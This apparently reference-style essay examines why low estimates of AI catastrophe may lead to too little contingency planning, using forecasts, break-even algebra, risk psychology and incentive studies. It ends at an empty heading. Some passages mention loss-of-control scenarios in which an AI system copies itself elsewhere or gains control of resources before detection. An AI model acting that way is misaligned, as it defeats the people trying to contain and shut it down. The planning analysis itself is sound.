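# Why low probability estimates for AI catastrophe can crowd out contingency planning

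## Estimates of AI catastrophe and what contingency plans do

A contingency plan sets out in advance who will do what, and with which resources, if a particular failure occurs. Hospitals keep such plans for power cuts, and central banks keep them for bank runs. Artificial intelligence is a newer candidate for this kind of planning. Some researchers and developers think advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, or by acting outside anyone's effective oversight, which is known as loss of control. Others think this is very unlikely. They still have to decide how much to prepare, and they may prepare less than even their own probability estimates justify. Whether they do, and why, is disputed.

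The definition above is close to the one in *Contingency planning* (2017), an entry in the official terminology of the United Nations disaster office (UNDRR). Under that definition, a plan has clearly identified roles and resources and needs regular updates and exercises. For a loss-of-control incident, a plan would name the person who can order a model shut down, the evidence that triggers the order, the engineers who can carry it out at any hour and the official to notify. Much of this did not exist in mid-2025. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

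Prevention differs from contingency planning in that it makes the failure less likely, but writers on AI emergencies often conflate the two. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) defines emergency preparedness as measures that make catastrophic outcomes less likely, which is prevention. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, use the phrase for efforts to predict, detect or prevent emergencies, although their advice to the US government also includes regular drills and response plans with preset triggers. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the distinction more clearly, treating incident response as a separate capacity from spotting risks early and changing policy quickly. The distinction matters because a developer can spend heavily on testing its models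 and still have nobody responsible for acting when the tests turn out to have missed something.

### When less planning is too little

Judging whether someone plans too little requires a standard for how much planning is enough. The usual standard is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $100 million.

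Institutions do not always weight the consequences of an event by its probability. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) describes a scoring method that the US Department of Homeland Security frequently used to decide which targets to protect from terrorists. Officials gave a target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 points for the likelihood of one, so a target that nobody would ever attack could still qualify for protection. Mueller and Stewart think that this and similar habits led the country to overspend badly on unlikely attacks, in a decade when extra domestic security cost more than a trillion dollars. A small probability can therefore sometimes lead to far too much preparation rather than too little, particularly when the event is vivid and recent.

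A low estimate crowds out contingency planning when it causes less planning than that estimate, multiplied by the stakes, would justify. Suppose one ministry puts the chance of a disaster at 10% and another puts it at 1%, with everything else equal. The second ministry faces a tenth of the expected loss, so it is not necessarily making a mistake if it pays for fewer plans. Crowding out occurs only if it plans less than its own 1% estimate justifies, and does so because the estimate is low. If officials would have neglected the plan at 10% too, because unused plans do not win them promotion, the estimate is more an excuse than a cause. Causation can also run the other way, since a ministry that does not want to pay for a plan has a reason to settle on a low number.

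A survey showing that worried organisations plan more than relaxed ones would therefore be weak evidence that their estimates affect their planning. Better evidence would come from seeing what happens to planning when only the estimate changes, or only the incentives.

### What the low estimates are estimates of

The broadest recent set of estimates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

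In one question, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the median expert's estimates for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

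Neither set of figures is an overall forecast. A planner who uses the 0.08% figure also assumes, perhaps without noticing, that progress will be slow. That assumption looks doubtful. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the panel's previous wave, found that the median expert expected the best AI model to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. The evaluation group METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before that survey had closed.

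The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gives this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. If such an event does happen, both experts and superforecasters put the chance that it happens before 2031 at 25%, and before 2035 at 50%. Multiplying the experts' medians gives rough estimates of about 15% before 2031 and 31% before 2035.

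So the same experts, in the same survey, gave one estimate below 0.1% and another above 60%. Whether they think an AI disaster is unlikely depends on which disaster and by when. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about outcomes such as a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a probability of at least 10% by 2030 if nobody takes further precautions. Part of the gap from LEAP's figures surely comes from MIT's lower threshold for harm, and part may come from MIT reporting means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians.

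Organisations write contingency plans for failures rather than probabilities, and failures of very different sizes can begin in similar ways. The LEAP forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, with military systems next. A utility that has decided who may disconnect an AI system from the grid, and who then runs the grid by hand, has a plan for the 62% event and perhaps for the first hours of the 1% event. RAND researchers look for such "no regret" investments, which would benefit societies whether or not a given new risk materialises. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* adds that the plans have to exist long before the crisis.

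Planning only for smaller, likelier AI incidents provides some of what a larger one requires, but possibly not the most important part. Disconnecting a system that has copied itself elsewhere is a different problem from disconnecting a faulty one. Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough in a loss-of-control event, and that containment may fail if the system has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices.

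One older set of forecasts, from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is still relevant to crowding out. In the tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters debated risks to humanity over several months. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. The median AI expert gave 0.35% and 12%. Yet when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The only exception was a question about dividing $50 billion from scratch, on which the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first at the end of the tournament.

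In a follow-up project in 2023, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a group of sceptics whose median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12% and another group whose median was 20%. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying.

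So a low estimate does not have to make people lose interest. But this evidence comes from asking thoughtful people to divide hypothetical money, mostly for prevention. Their position differed from a finance ministry's because they had spent weeks thinking about the subject and had no budget to defend.

No one has found a good way to tell whose long-range estimates deserve more trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the 2022 participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then. Still, accuracy on the short-run questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, had almost no correlation with views on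 risk by 2100, so planners cannot use the forecasters' records to dismiss either the high estimates or the low ones.

### The probability at which a plan pays

If the estimates are this uncertain, it helps to turn the problem around and ask how likely a disaster would have to be for a given plan to be worth its price. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster in a given year, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the fraction of that loss which the plan would save, and *C* the plan's yearly cost. Without the plan, the expected loss each year is *pL*. With it, the expected loss falls to *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, but there is also *C* to pay. The plan is the cheaper course when

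*p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *C* < *pL*,

which simplifies to *prL* > *C*, and so to

*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, above which a plan saves more on average than it costs. The planner only needs to judge whether the true probability is above or below it, which is often much easier than estimating the probability itself.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied the same reasoning to three American defences against a repeat of the hijackings of 11 September 2001. A light barrier that blocks the aisle whenever the cockpit door opens in flight would cost $13.5 million a year across the US fleet, and would be worth the cost if the chance of an otherwise successful attack exceeded 0.5% a year. For arming and training pilots, the threshold is 2% a year. The air marshal service costs $1.2 billion a year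 and would be worth it only if there were otherwise more than two successful attacks every year. Someone who puts the annual chance of such an attack at 1% should therefore buy the barrier but not the other two measures. How much to prepare depends on what the available plans cost and how well they work, as well as on the probability estimate.

Their measures are mostly prevention, but the same algebra applies to contingency plans. Expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe, *p*, multiplied by the loss if it happens, *L*. Prevention reduces *p* and a contingency plan reduces *L*. Good prevention therefore weakens the case for a contingency plan, because the plan is less likely to be needed, and planning less for that reason is not crowding out.

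In an example with invented figures, a plan costs $10 million a year and prepares for an AI-driven failure that would do $100 billion in damage. If the failure happened, the plan would prevent 5% of that damage, or $5 billion. The break-even probability is $10 million divided by $5 billion, which is 0.2% a year, or one such failure every 500 years.

The experts' 62%, spread evenly over the years to 2050, comes to about 4% a year, twenty times the break-even figure of 0.2%. This comparison makes the plan look better than it is, because an event can qualify with 50 deaths and far less than $100 billion in damage. For a $1 billion loss, with everything else the same, the break-even probability is 20% a year and the plan isn't worth the money. But the plan would still roughly pay for itself if only one in twenty of these events reached $100 billion.

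The calculation is harder for the larger catastrophe. The slow-progress figure of 0.08% by 2030 is about 0.02% a year, a tenth of the break-even probability in the illustration. But a loss of a tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, and using that loss in the formula lowers the break-even probability by orders of magnitude. *r* is probably lower as well, since nobody should expect a $10 million plan to prevent 5% of such a loss. The result then depends on how much preparation can achieve, which is also a central quantity in the economist Charles Jones's model of spending on AI risk. *r* is the number planners know least about, and it may be close to zero for a plan that nobody has rehearsed.

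The formula also gives a dollar lost in a catastrophe the same weight as any other dollar. Stewart and Mueller defend this for governments and large companies, which can absorb losses that would ruin a household. The defence is reasonable for a hijacked aircraft but much weaker for an event that would ruin the government too. Giving more weight to losses on that scale would lower the break-even probability further.

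The main views about low estimates differ on what people do when their own estimate is above the break-even probability but still feels small. If people treat risks below a threshold of concern as zero, planning should stop abruptly at some level where it would still be worthwhile, and should resume when someone restates the same risk over a longer period. If incentives keep plans thin, plans should be thin even among people with high estimates, and should improve when the law or liability changes but the estimates do not. If a small plan is the right response to a small risk, planning should shrink roughly in proportion to expected loss, and people should still make the cheap plans that are worthwhile at their own estimates.

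## The view that small probabilities are treated as zero

The economist Howard Kunreuther spent decades studying why many people who could lose their homes to a flood leave them uninsured, even when the government subsidises the cover. He and several co-authors proposed that people first ask whether the probability of a loss is big enough to bother with. If it isn't, they stop there, without multiplying the probability by the size of the loss. On this view, an official who hears that an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance may give it no attention, rather than a little.

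### The threshold of concern

In *Managing Catastrophic Risk*, Kunreuther and Heal (2012) describe the rule as a comparison between the probability a decision maker perceives, *p*, and a threshold of concern, *p**. The decision maker takes no protective measures when *p* is below the threshold and considers protection worth having when *p* is above it. The rule does not depend on the size of the loss, whereas in the break-even formula a larger loss lowers the probability at which a plan becomes worthwhile.

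The invented $10 million plan from the previous section would save $5 billion in a disaster, so it breaks even at 0.2% a year. Suppose the officials in charge treat any probability below 1% as zero. At an estimate of 1.1%, they buy the plan. At 0.9% they do nothing, although the plan would save $45 million a year on average for its $10 million. Here the low estimate has crowded out a plan worth buying. They also do nothing at 0.1%, which is the right decision because 0.1% is below the break-even point.

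*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reported laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One of two proposed explanations was that people treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The other was that each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, which would also make people neglect disasters, but without a sudden cut-off.

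People can barely tell small probabilities apart, which is one reason to expect a cut-off below which they treat probabilities as zero. In an experiment by Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman, participants judged the safety of an imaginary chemical plant. Their judgments did not differ whether the chance of a fatal discharge was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, even though they had the risk of dying in a car accident for comparison.

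### When finding out costs more than it seems worth

In *Ignoring Disaster* (2001), Kunreuther and Pauly show how even perfectly rational people can ignore risks below a threshold probability if information is costly. The paper is a draft of the article they published as *Neglecting Disaster* (2004).

In their model, a homeowner knows how much a disaster would cost but not its probability, *p*, or the price of insurance. Insurers know the probability and charge *p*(1 + λ) per dollar of cover, where λ is a mark-up for expenses and profit. Finding out the probability and the price takes the homeowner a fixed amount of time and effort, *S*. The homeowner can ignore insurance, search for information and then decide, or buy at once from the first insurer. Ignoring insurance is best when *S* is high or when the homeowner suspects that insurance is a bad deal.

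Kunreuther and Pauly give no worked figures, so the ones here are invented. For simplicity, the insurer charges everyone in the district $2,000 for a year of cover. A flood would cost a homeowner $200,000. She thinks there is a 10% chance that her house stands on the flood plain, where floods have a 1% chance each year, and a 90% chance that it stands on safe ground. On the flood plain her expected loss would be $2,000 a year, but she dislikes risk and would pay $3,000 to be rid of it. Insurance is therefore worth a net $1,000 to her if she is on the flood plain and wastes $2,000 if she isn't. She could find out in an afternoon of her time, which she values at $150. She is selling the house in a year, so only one year of cover matters.

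| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore insurance | none | $0 |
| Buy at once | 10% × $1,000 − 90% × $2,000 | −$1,700 |
| Search, then buy only if on the flood plain | 10% × $1,000 − $150 | −$50 |

Her best choice is to ignore the matter. Searching would be worthwhile only if she thought the chance of being on the flood plain was above 15%, which amounts to an annual flood risk above 0.15%. Below that level, she acts exactly as if the risk were zero, even though she never believed it was.

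Now suppose 10,000 households are in her position and their guesses are right on average. About 1,000 of them are on the flood plain, and together they forgo $1 million of net benefit a year. Searching would cost the 10,000 households $1.5 million in total, so each is right not to search. But they could all learn whether they are on the flood plain from a single public survey, which might cost $100,000. No household has a reason to pay for the survey, and their individually reasonable neglect costs the district $900,000.

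Neglecting a small risk can also hurt people who had no part in the decision. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and southeastern Canada, when a failure at one Ohio utility imposed costs on other utilities and their customers. A utility that counts only its own losses will spend too little on reliability, even if it knows the odds of a failure accurately.

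Unlike the homeowner, a government could pay for the survey itself. It also faces much larger stakes, which make searching more worthwhile in this model, though not under the simple threshold rule. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 5% chance that the annual risk of the $100 billion AI failure is 1%, and a 95% chance that it is practically nil. Its average estimate is 0.05%, below the 0.2% at which the $10 million plan breaks even, so it should not buy the plan yet. But if the risk turned out to be 1%, the plan would be worth a net $40 million a year. A 5% chance of learning that is worth $2 million a year, so the ministry should pay for a study that costs less than this and can settle the question.

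A ministry probably can't buy a reliable estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, because forecasters' track records don't show whose long-range estimates to trust. Homeowners can at least infer something about their risk from their insurance premium, since insurers set it with the risk in mind. If the ministry can't get a reliable estimate, it has to either ignore the risk or prepare without knowing how likely it is. The search-cost model could justify not searching for the probability, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk.

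Some evidence supports the model as a description of what people do. *Insurance Decision-Making and Market Behavior* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2005) cites a 1978 field survey in which 60% of uninsured homeowners in disaster-prone areas had no idea that they could insure against floods or earthquakes, so they clearly hadn't searched. Other evidence suggests that the cost of searching is not the main obstacle. In a study of risky managerial decisions that Kunreuther and Pauly describe in their draft, only 22% of participants asked for the probabilities. When the experimenters gave another group precise probabilities, fewer than 20% mentioned them while thinking aloud.

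### One year at a time, with nothing to remember

If the homeowner had planned to stay for ten years, the same $150 would have bought her ten years of benefit, and searching would have been well worth it. People often judge a lasting risk as if only the next year counted. A flood with a 1% chance each year has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of happening at least once in 25 years. Kunreuther and Pauly expect that someone who dismisses the 1% figure will pay attention to the 22% figure. Later insurance experiments tested whether presenting the risk over a longer period has this effect.

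Restating the risk over a longer period should not change the decision of someone who follows expected loss. The plan's benefits and costs both grow over 25 years, so a plan worth its cost when the risk is 0.2% a year is still worth it when the risk is given as 4.9% over 25 years. Only someone who treats risks below a threshold as zero would decide differently. AI forecasts also give very different figures depending on the period. A minister who expects to be in office until 2030 may consider only the experts' slow-progress figure of 0.08% by that year, although their figure for 2100 is 2%.

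People also judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A flood makes another seem probable, but the effect fades. Behavioral Scientist's *Thinking Realistically About Disaster Risk* notes that people buy flood insurance after a flood and that coverage falls again within a few years if they have no reason to claim.

An event without precedent doesn't get even this temporary attention until it happens, when it is too late for a contingency plan. Even specialists can neglect unlikely events. Kunreuther and Heal report that American insurers went on covering terrorism in most commercial policies without charging for it, even after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. The attacks of September 2001 then cost insurers and reinsurers more than $35 billion. The insurers had an example to remember, but it was much smaller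 than the 2001 attacks. Similarly, a minor AI incident would not necessarily make a major one easier to imagine.

### How "unlikely" becomes "no" in an organisation

Jackson and Kunreuther (1981), in *Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk*, argue that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission fell into the same pattern, even though an organisation can employ analysts to do the arithmetic.

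The commission required nuclear plants to have an expensive emergency system for cooling the reactor core. Once satisfied with the system, it removed core overheating from the list of credible accidents it used to test plant designs. From then on, it tested designs only against accidents in which the cooling worked. Nobody compared the standard reactor with designs that might have coped better with an overheated core, because the commission had ruled out overheating. Separate offices reviewed separate parts of each plant, and the commissioners never saw the alternatives. After a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the commission tightened its fire protection rules but rejected the argument that the fire had shown that cores could overheat, and in 1979 part of the core at Three Mile Island melted.

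These examples illustrate the hypothesis but don't test it. They also don't show that the commission was careless about safety, and the industry complained that it demanded too much. Spending went into prevention, and the commission's confidence in prevention became a reason not to consider what would happen if it failed. An AI developer that trusts its safety testing could make the same mistake.

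More ordinary procedures can have a similar effect. Many organisations keep a risk register, a list that scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact and multiplies the two. Suppose a company's board discusses only risks that score 8 or more. It would discuss a server outage that scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, but not an AI failure that would ruin the company and scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Yet if the outage has a 50% chance of costing $1 million and the AI failure has a 0.5% chance of costing $2 billion, the expected loss from the AI failure is $10 million, twenty times the $500,000 expected from the outage.

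A company can treat a small chance of AI catastrophe as zero even if no one there believes it is zero. An analyst writes "0.5%, very uncertain", a manager shortens this to "unlikely", and the secretary who prepares the board papers includes only the top ten risks. A director sees nothing about AI on the list and assumes there is nothing to plan for. Governments also use cut-offs. Hilton told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that Britain's national risk assessment left out anything below a likelihood of 1 in 100,000. The committee's report, the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), found a bias against unlikely risks with a high impact.

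Estimates can also get lower as they pass up an organization. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 launches, while managers spoke of 1 in 100,000. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets, warned that cold could make the rubber seals fail. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, then gave way when NASA officials objected. But those officials were impatient to launch, so the case supports the view that incentives distort planning at least as well as it supports the view that people treat probabilities below some threshold as zero.

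### Big bang, low bar

Price generalizes from such cases that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He would like the slogan "Big bang, low bar" to become as familiar as "correlation is not causation". The principle keeps a threshold of concern but lowers it as the stakes rise, just as the break-even probability falls.

Price criticizes a 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. His argument is about who bears the burden of proof, not whether the danger is real. A hospital emergency room accepts many false alarms because missing a heart attack is much worse. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free because it considers convicting an innocent person worse. Price argues that if wrongly dismissing an existential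 risk is far worse than wrongly worrying about one, the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss it. He argues that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to meet that burden, especially when leading researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley were among the worried.

Price takes the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The comparison is loose, since it is unclear what corresponds to one flight in the development of AI. This hardly affects his conclusion, though, because even the experts' figure of 0.08% is 8,000 times higher than one in 10 million.

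It is less clear that *Nature*'s editors had rounded a small probability down to zero. In the passages Price quotes, they complain that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms and helps technology companies avoid regulation. Someone could believe that and still put the risk at 5%. Price answers that good governance has to deal with both kinds of risk anyway. That is sensible, but his principle only establishes that a risk deserves attention, not how much to spend on plans for it.

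### The objection from prospect theory

The best-known psychological theory of risk seems to predict the opposite of neglect. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, people give small probabilities too much weight. In the 1992 version, a stated probability *p* of a loss receives the weight

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is about 0.69, a value that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices between gambles. A 1% chance of a loss then counts as about 4%, and a 0.1% chance as about 0.8%. Officials who thought like this would prepare too much for an AI catastrophe, and the smaller their estimate, the greater the exaggeration.

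There is good evidence for such overweighting. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky, in *Probabilistic Insurance*, asked people about a policy with a 1% chance of not paying out. A 1% discount would roughly offset that risk, but people wanted more than 20% off the premium. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur. The American domestic security spending that Mueller and Stewart criticise also suggests that officials do not treat small risks as zero.

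Those who believe people neglect small probabilities have two replies. The first comes from prospect theory itself, in which people simplify a choice before they weigh it. During this editing stage they may discard a very unlikely outcome, but if they keep it, they give it too much weight. An insurance experiment by Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey fits this pattern. When faced with an unlikely loss, many participants offered nothing for insurance and others offered far more than the expected loss.

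This reply defends the theory but weakens it, because the theory now fits both a ministry that spends nothing and one that spends heavily. To be useful, it has to predict which risks people will discard. The mechanisms above suggest that people discard risks that are presented as a yearly figure and bring no example to mind. The risk of an AI catastrophe often fits that description, unlike the risk of a terrorist attack in 2002.

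The other reply is that people respond differently to risks they read about and risks they learn about from experience. In most prospect-theory experiments, participants read the probability. Outside the laboratory, people often have only their own past to go on, and it usually doesn't include a rare event. Someone who has spent 20 years in a job has an 82% chance of never having seen an event that happens in 1% of years. People who learn from experience tend to give rare events too little weight, and psychologists call the difference the description–experience gap.

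Both sides of this gap apply to AI catastrophe, because officials can judge the risk from experience or from published forecasts. No official has experienced such a catastrophe, but even if the annual risk were 1%, there would be about a 90% chance of a decade without one. Officials who rely on forecasts may judge the risk differently, since people who consider a stated probability carefully don't seem to ignore it. In *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly found that 63% of participants behaved consistently with expected utility theory in a hurricane experiment that gave them both the probability and the losses.

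Neglect is therefore most likely when nobody gives decision-makers a probability estimate. This complicates the claim that low estimates crowd out planning. If a board never saw the estimate, a higher one would have changed its decision only if it was high enough to get onto the agenda.

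## The view that incentives keep plans thin

A board that accepts the low estimate may still decide against a contingency plan because the company would have to pay for it and most of the people it would protect are outsiders. If that is the reason, the estimate has little to do with the decision, and a board that thought the risk was ten times higher might well decide the same way.

### Who bears the loss

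The break-even probability depends on whose loss goes into the formula. The invented plan from the opening section costs $10 million a year and would save $5 billion in a $100 billion AI failure, so for society it is worthwhile above 0.2% a year. Now suppose the developer would bear only 5% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business. The plan then saves the developer 5% of $5 billion, or $250 million, and its break-even probability is

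$10 million / $250 million = 4% a year,

which is twenty times society's. In general, a developer that bears a share *s* of the loss has a break-even probability of *C* / (*srL*), or society's figure divided by *s*.

A developer that put the risk at 3% a year would expect such a disaster about once every 33 years. It would still save money by skipping the plan, because the plan would spare it only $7.5 million a year on average. Skipping the plan would leave society $140 million a year worse off. At any estimate between 0.2% and 4%, the plan is worth buying for society but not for the developer, so changing the estimate within that range would not change the developer's decision.

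A firm may also own too little to compensate its victims. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) judged that a sudden $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt most AI start-ups but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic ones.

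Limited assets weaken the incentive to make contingency plans more than the incentive to prevent a disaster. Suppose the developer bears only 5% of the $100 billion in damage because it has only $5 billion. If a plan cuts the damage to $95 billion, the developer is still ruined and saves nothing, so no probability is high enough to justify the plan's cost. Preventing the disaster would still save the company. Limited assets can even encourage spending on prevention, because a firm that may go bankrupt is partly spending money its victims would otherwise have received. As Trout notes, this effect applies only to precautions that make an accident less likely, and it matters little when the accident is already improbable. Still, a start-up could have good reasons to test its models carefully but no incentive to plan for what happens if the tests are wrong.

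A firm's incentive to plan also depends on whether the victims would be its customers. Customers who are hurt can take their business elsewhere, and the threat of losing them partly substitutes for liability. If incentives explain thin plans, we would expect developers to be better prepared for outages that annoy subscribers than for harm to people who aren't customers.

### Expecting a rescue

People who expect help after a disaster have less reason to prepare for it, a tendency called charity hazard. *Charity Hazard* (Raschky and Weck-Hannemann, 2007) discusses it as a reason so much of the damage from Europe's 2002 floods was uninsured. Governments paid out billions of euros afterwards, and hardly anyone would believe them if they announced that they wouldn't pay next time. A company that much of the economy relies on can expect similar help, as large banks could before 2008.

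*Does Federal Disaster Assistance Reduce the Demand for Insurance Protection?* found that when the average disaster grant in a US ZIP code rose by $1,000, residents bought up to $6,000 less insurance on average. Loans that people had to repay had no systematic effect, which suggests that the effect came from aid being free. The grants mostly changed how much insurance people bought rather than whether they bought any, and where grants were small, people bought more. *An experimental study of charity hazard* (2019) found that even uncertain government compensation reduced demand for flood insurance. However, *Natural Disasters and Governmental Aid* (2017), a study of German homeowners, describes earlier empirical results as ambiguous.

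People may also expect more help than they will get. Behavioral Scientist notes that American relief payments are very low in practice and depend on politics. A homeowner who counts on them might judge the chance of a flood correctly and still prepare too little.

These studies concern insurance, which determines who pays for damage rather than who responds to it. The same reasoning should still apply to contingency planning by a hospital or utility that expects the national government to take charge if its AI systems fail. It should apply less to the largest catastrophes, which could leave the government unable to help. Charity hazard therefore better explains thin plans for a $100 billion accident than for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

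### Rivals who don't wait

Trout thinks that the race for market share distorts the decisions of leading AI developers more than limited assets do. If being first brings lasting customers, a dollar spent on a better model may earn more than a dollar spent on readiness. The danger of going out of business adds to the pressure. Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can fail because of an accident or poor profits. If poor profits are the more pressing threat, the firm takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take. Studies have found that firms with low operating margins have less safe products or more workplace injuries. The evidence on competition itself is mixed, with studies disagreeing on whether it reduces pollution control.

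A developer's plan also protects its rivals. An accident as notorious as the one at Three Mile Island could damage the whole AI industry, so every developer benefits when one of them contains an incident, including those that paid nothing to prepare for it. Competitors can also copy a shutdown procedure once one developer has worked it out.

The risk of a false alarm probably deters a large developer more than the $10 million does. A serious plan gives somebody authority to switch off a product that customers depend on, perhaps in response to an ambiguous warning, while competitors keep theirs running. A false alarm could cost far more than the plan itself. The formula's *C* should include that cost, which raises the break-even probability for both the firm and society, though society loses less if customers move to a competitor.

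### No reward for a contained disaster

A manager who holds a post for only a few years will probably leave before any disaster happens, but the cost of a contingency plan appears in every budget. If a disaster does begin and the plan works, people may think the incident was never going to be serious.

Politicians have a similar problem, and there are data on how voters respond to their disaster spending. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined county records of federal disaster spending, storm and earthquake damage, and votes in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county after higher federal disaster spending there in the previous three years. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, national swings, the amount of damage and the party's previous result.

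Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Only payments to individuals had this effect, not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

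The neglected spending apparently saved more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra found that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next one by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million in spending saved about $49 million, or $7.37 per dollar, within a single cycle. Including later cycles, with allowances for interest and wear on the projects, raised the return to about $15 per dollar.

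That $15 is an average, and the next project would presumably save less. More importantly, it is no evidence that a contingency plan returns fifteen times its cost, because the category ranged from flood control to firefighter training and hurricane planning grants. When Healy and Malhotra looked separately at spending meant to improve the emergency response, they found no significant effect on damage. The savings seem to have come from the other projects, many of which count as prevention. Response spending may have saved lives, which their figures for property and crop damage would not capture.

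Later work has confirmed that voters do not reward prevention but questioned whether this is because they prefer relief. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans cushioned town budgets against disasters, yet voters did not reward the mayors for them. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention before relief, while 20% would do the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Voters had also approved nine of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums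 in general. An experiment reported in *Prevention or relief?* (2026) likewise found no preference for relief.

The most likely explanation is that voters would reward preparation but seldom hear about it. Respondents in the study by Gilens and colleagues knew what each governor had done, whereas real voters see relief on the news and rarely see a drainage project. Politicians may also misjudge voters. Legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. There is some evidence that voters reward preparation they can see. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025), in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, found that Mexico City neighbourhoods given a programme to help households through water shortages became more supportive of the party that ran it.

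An official who expects no credit for preparing will act much the same whether voters are indifferent or uninformed. But uninformed voters are easier to win over, which weakens the claim that democracies are bound to under-prepare. It is still hard to win voters over with AI contingency plans. A household can see a new water tank, but no household receives a list of people authorized to order a model shut down, and officials may want to keep parts of that list secret.

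### Estimates that follow the decision

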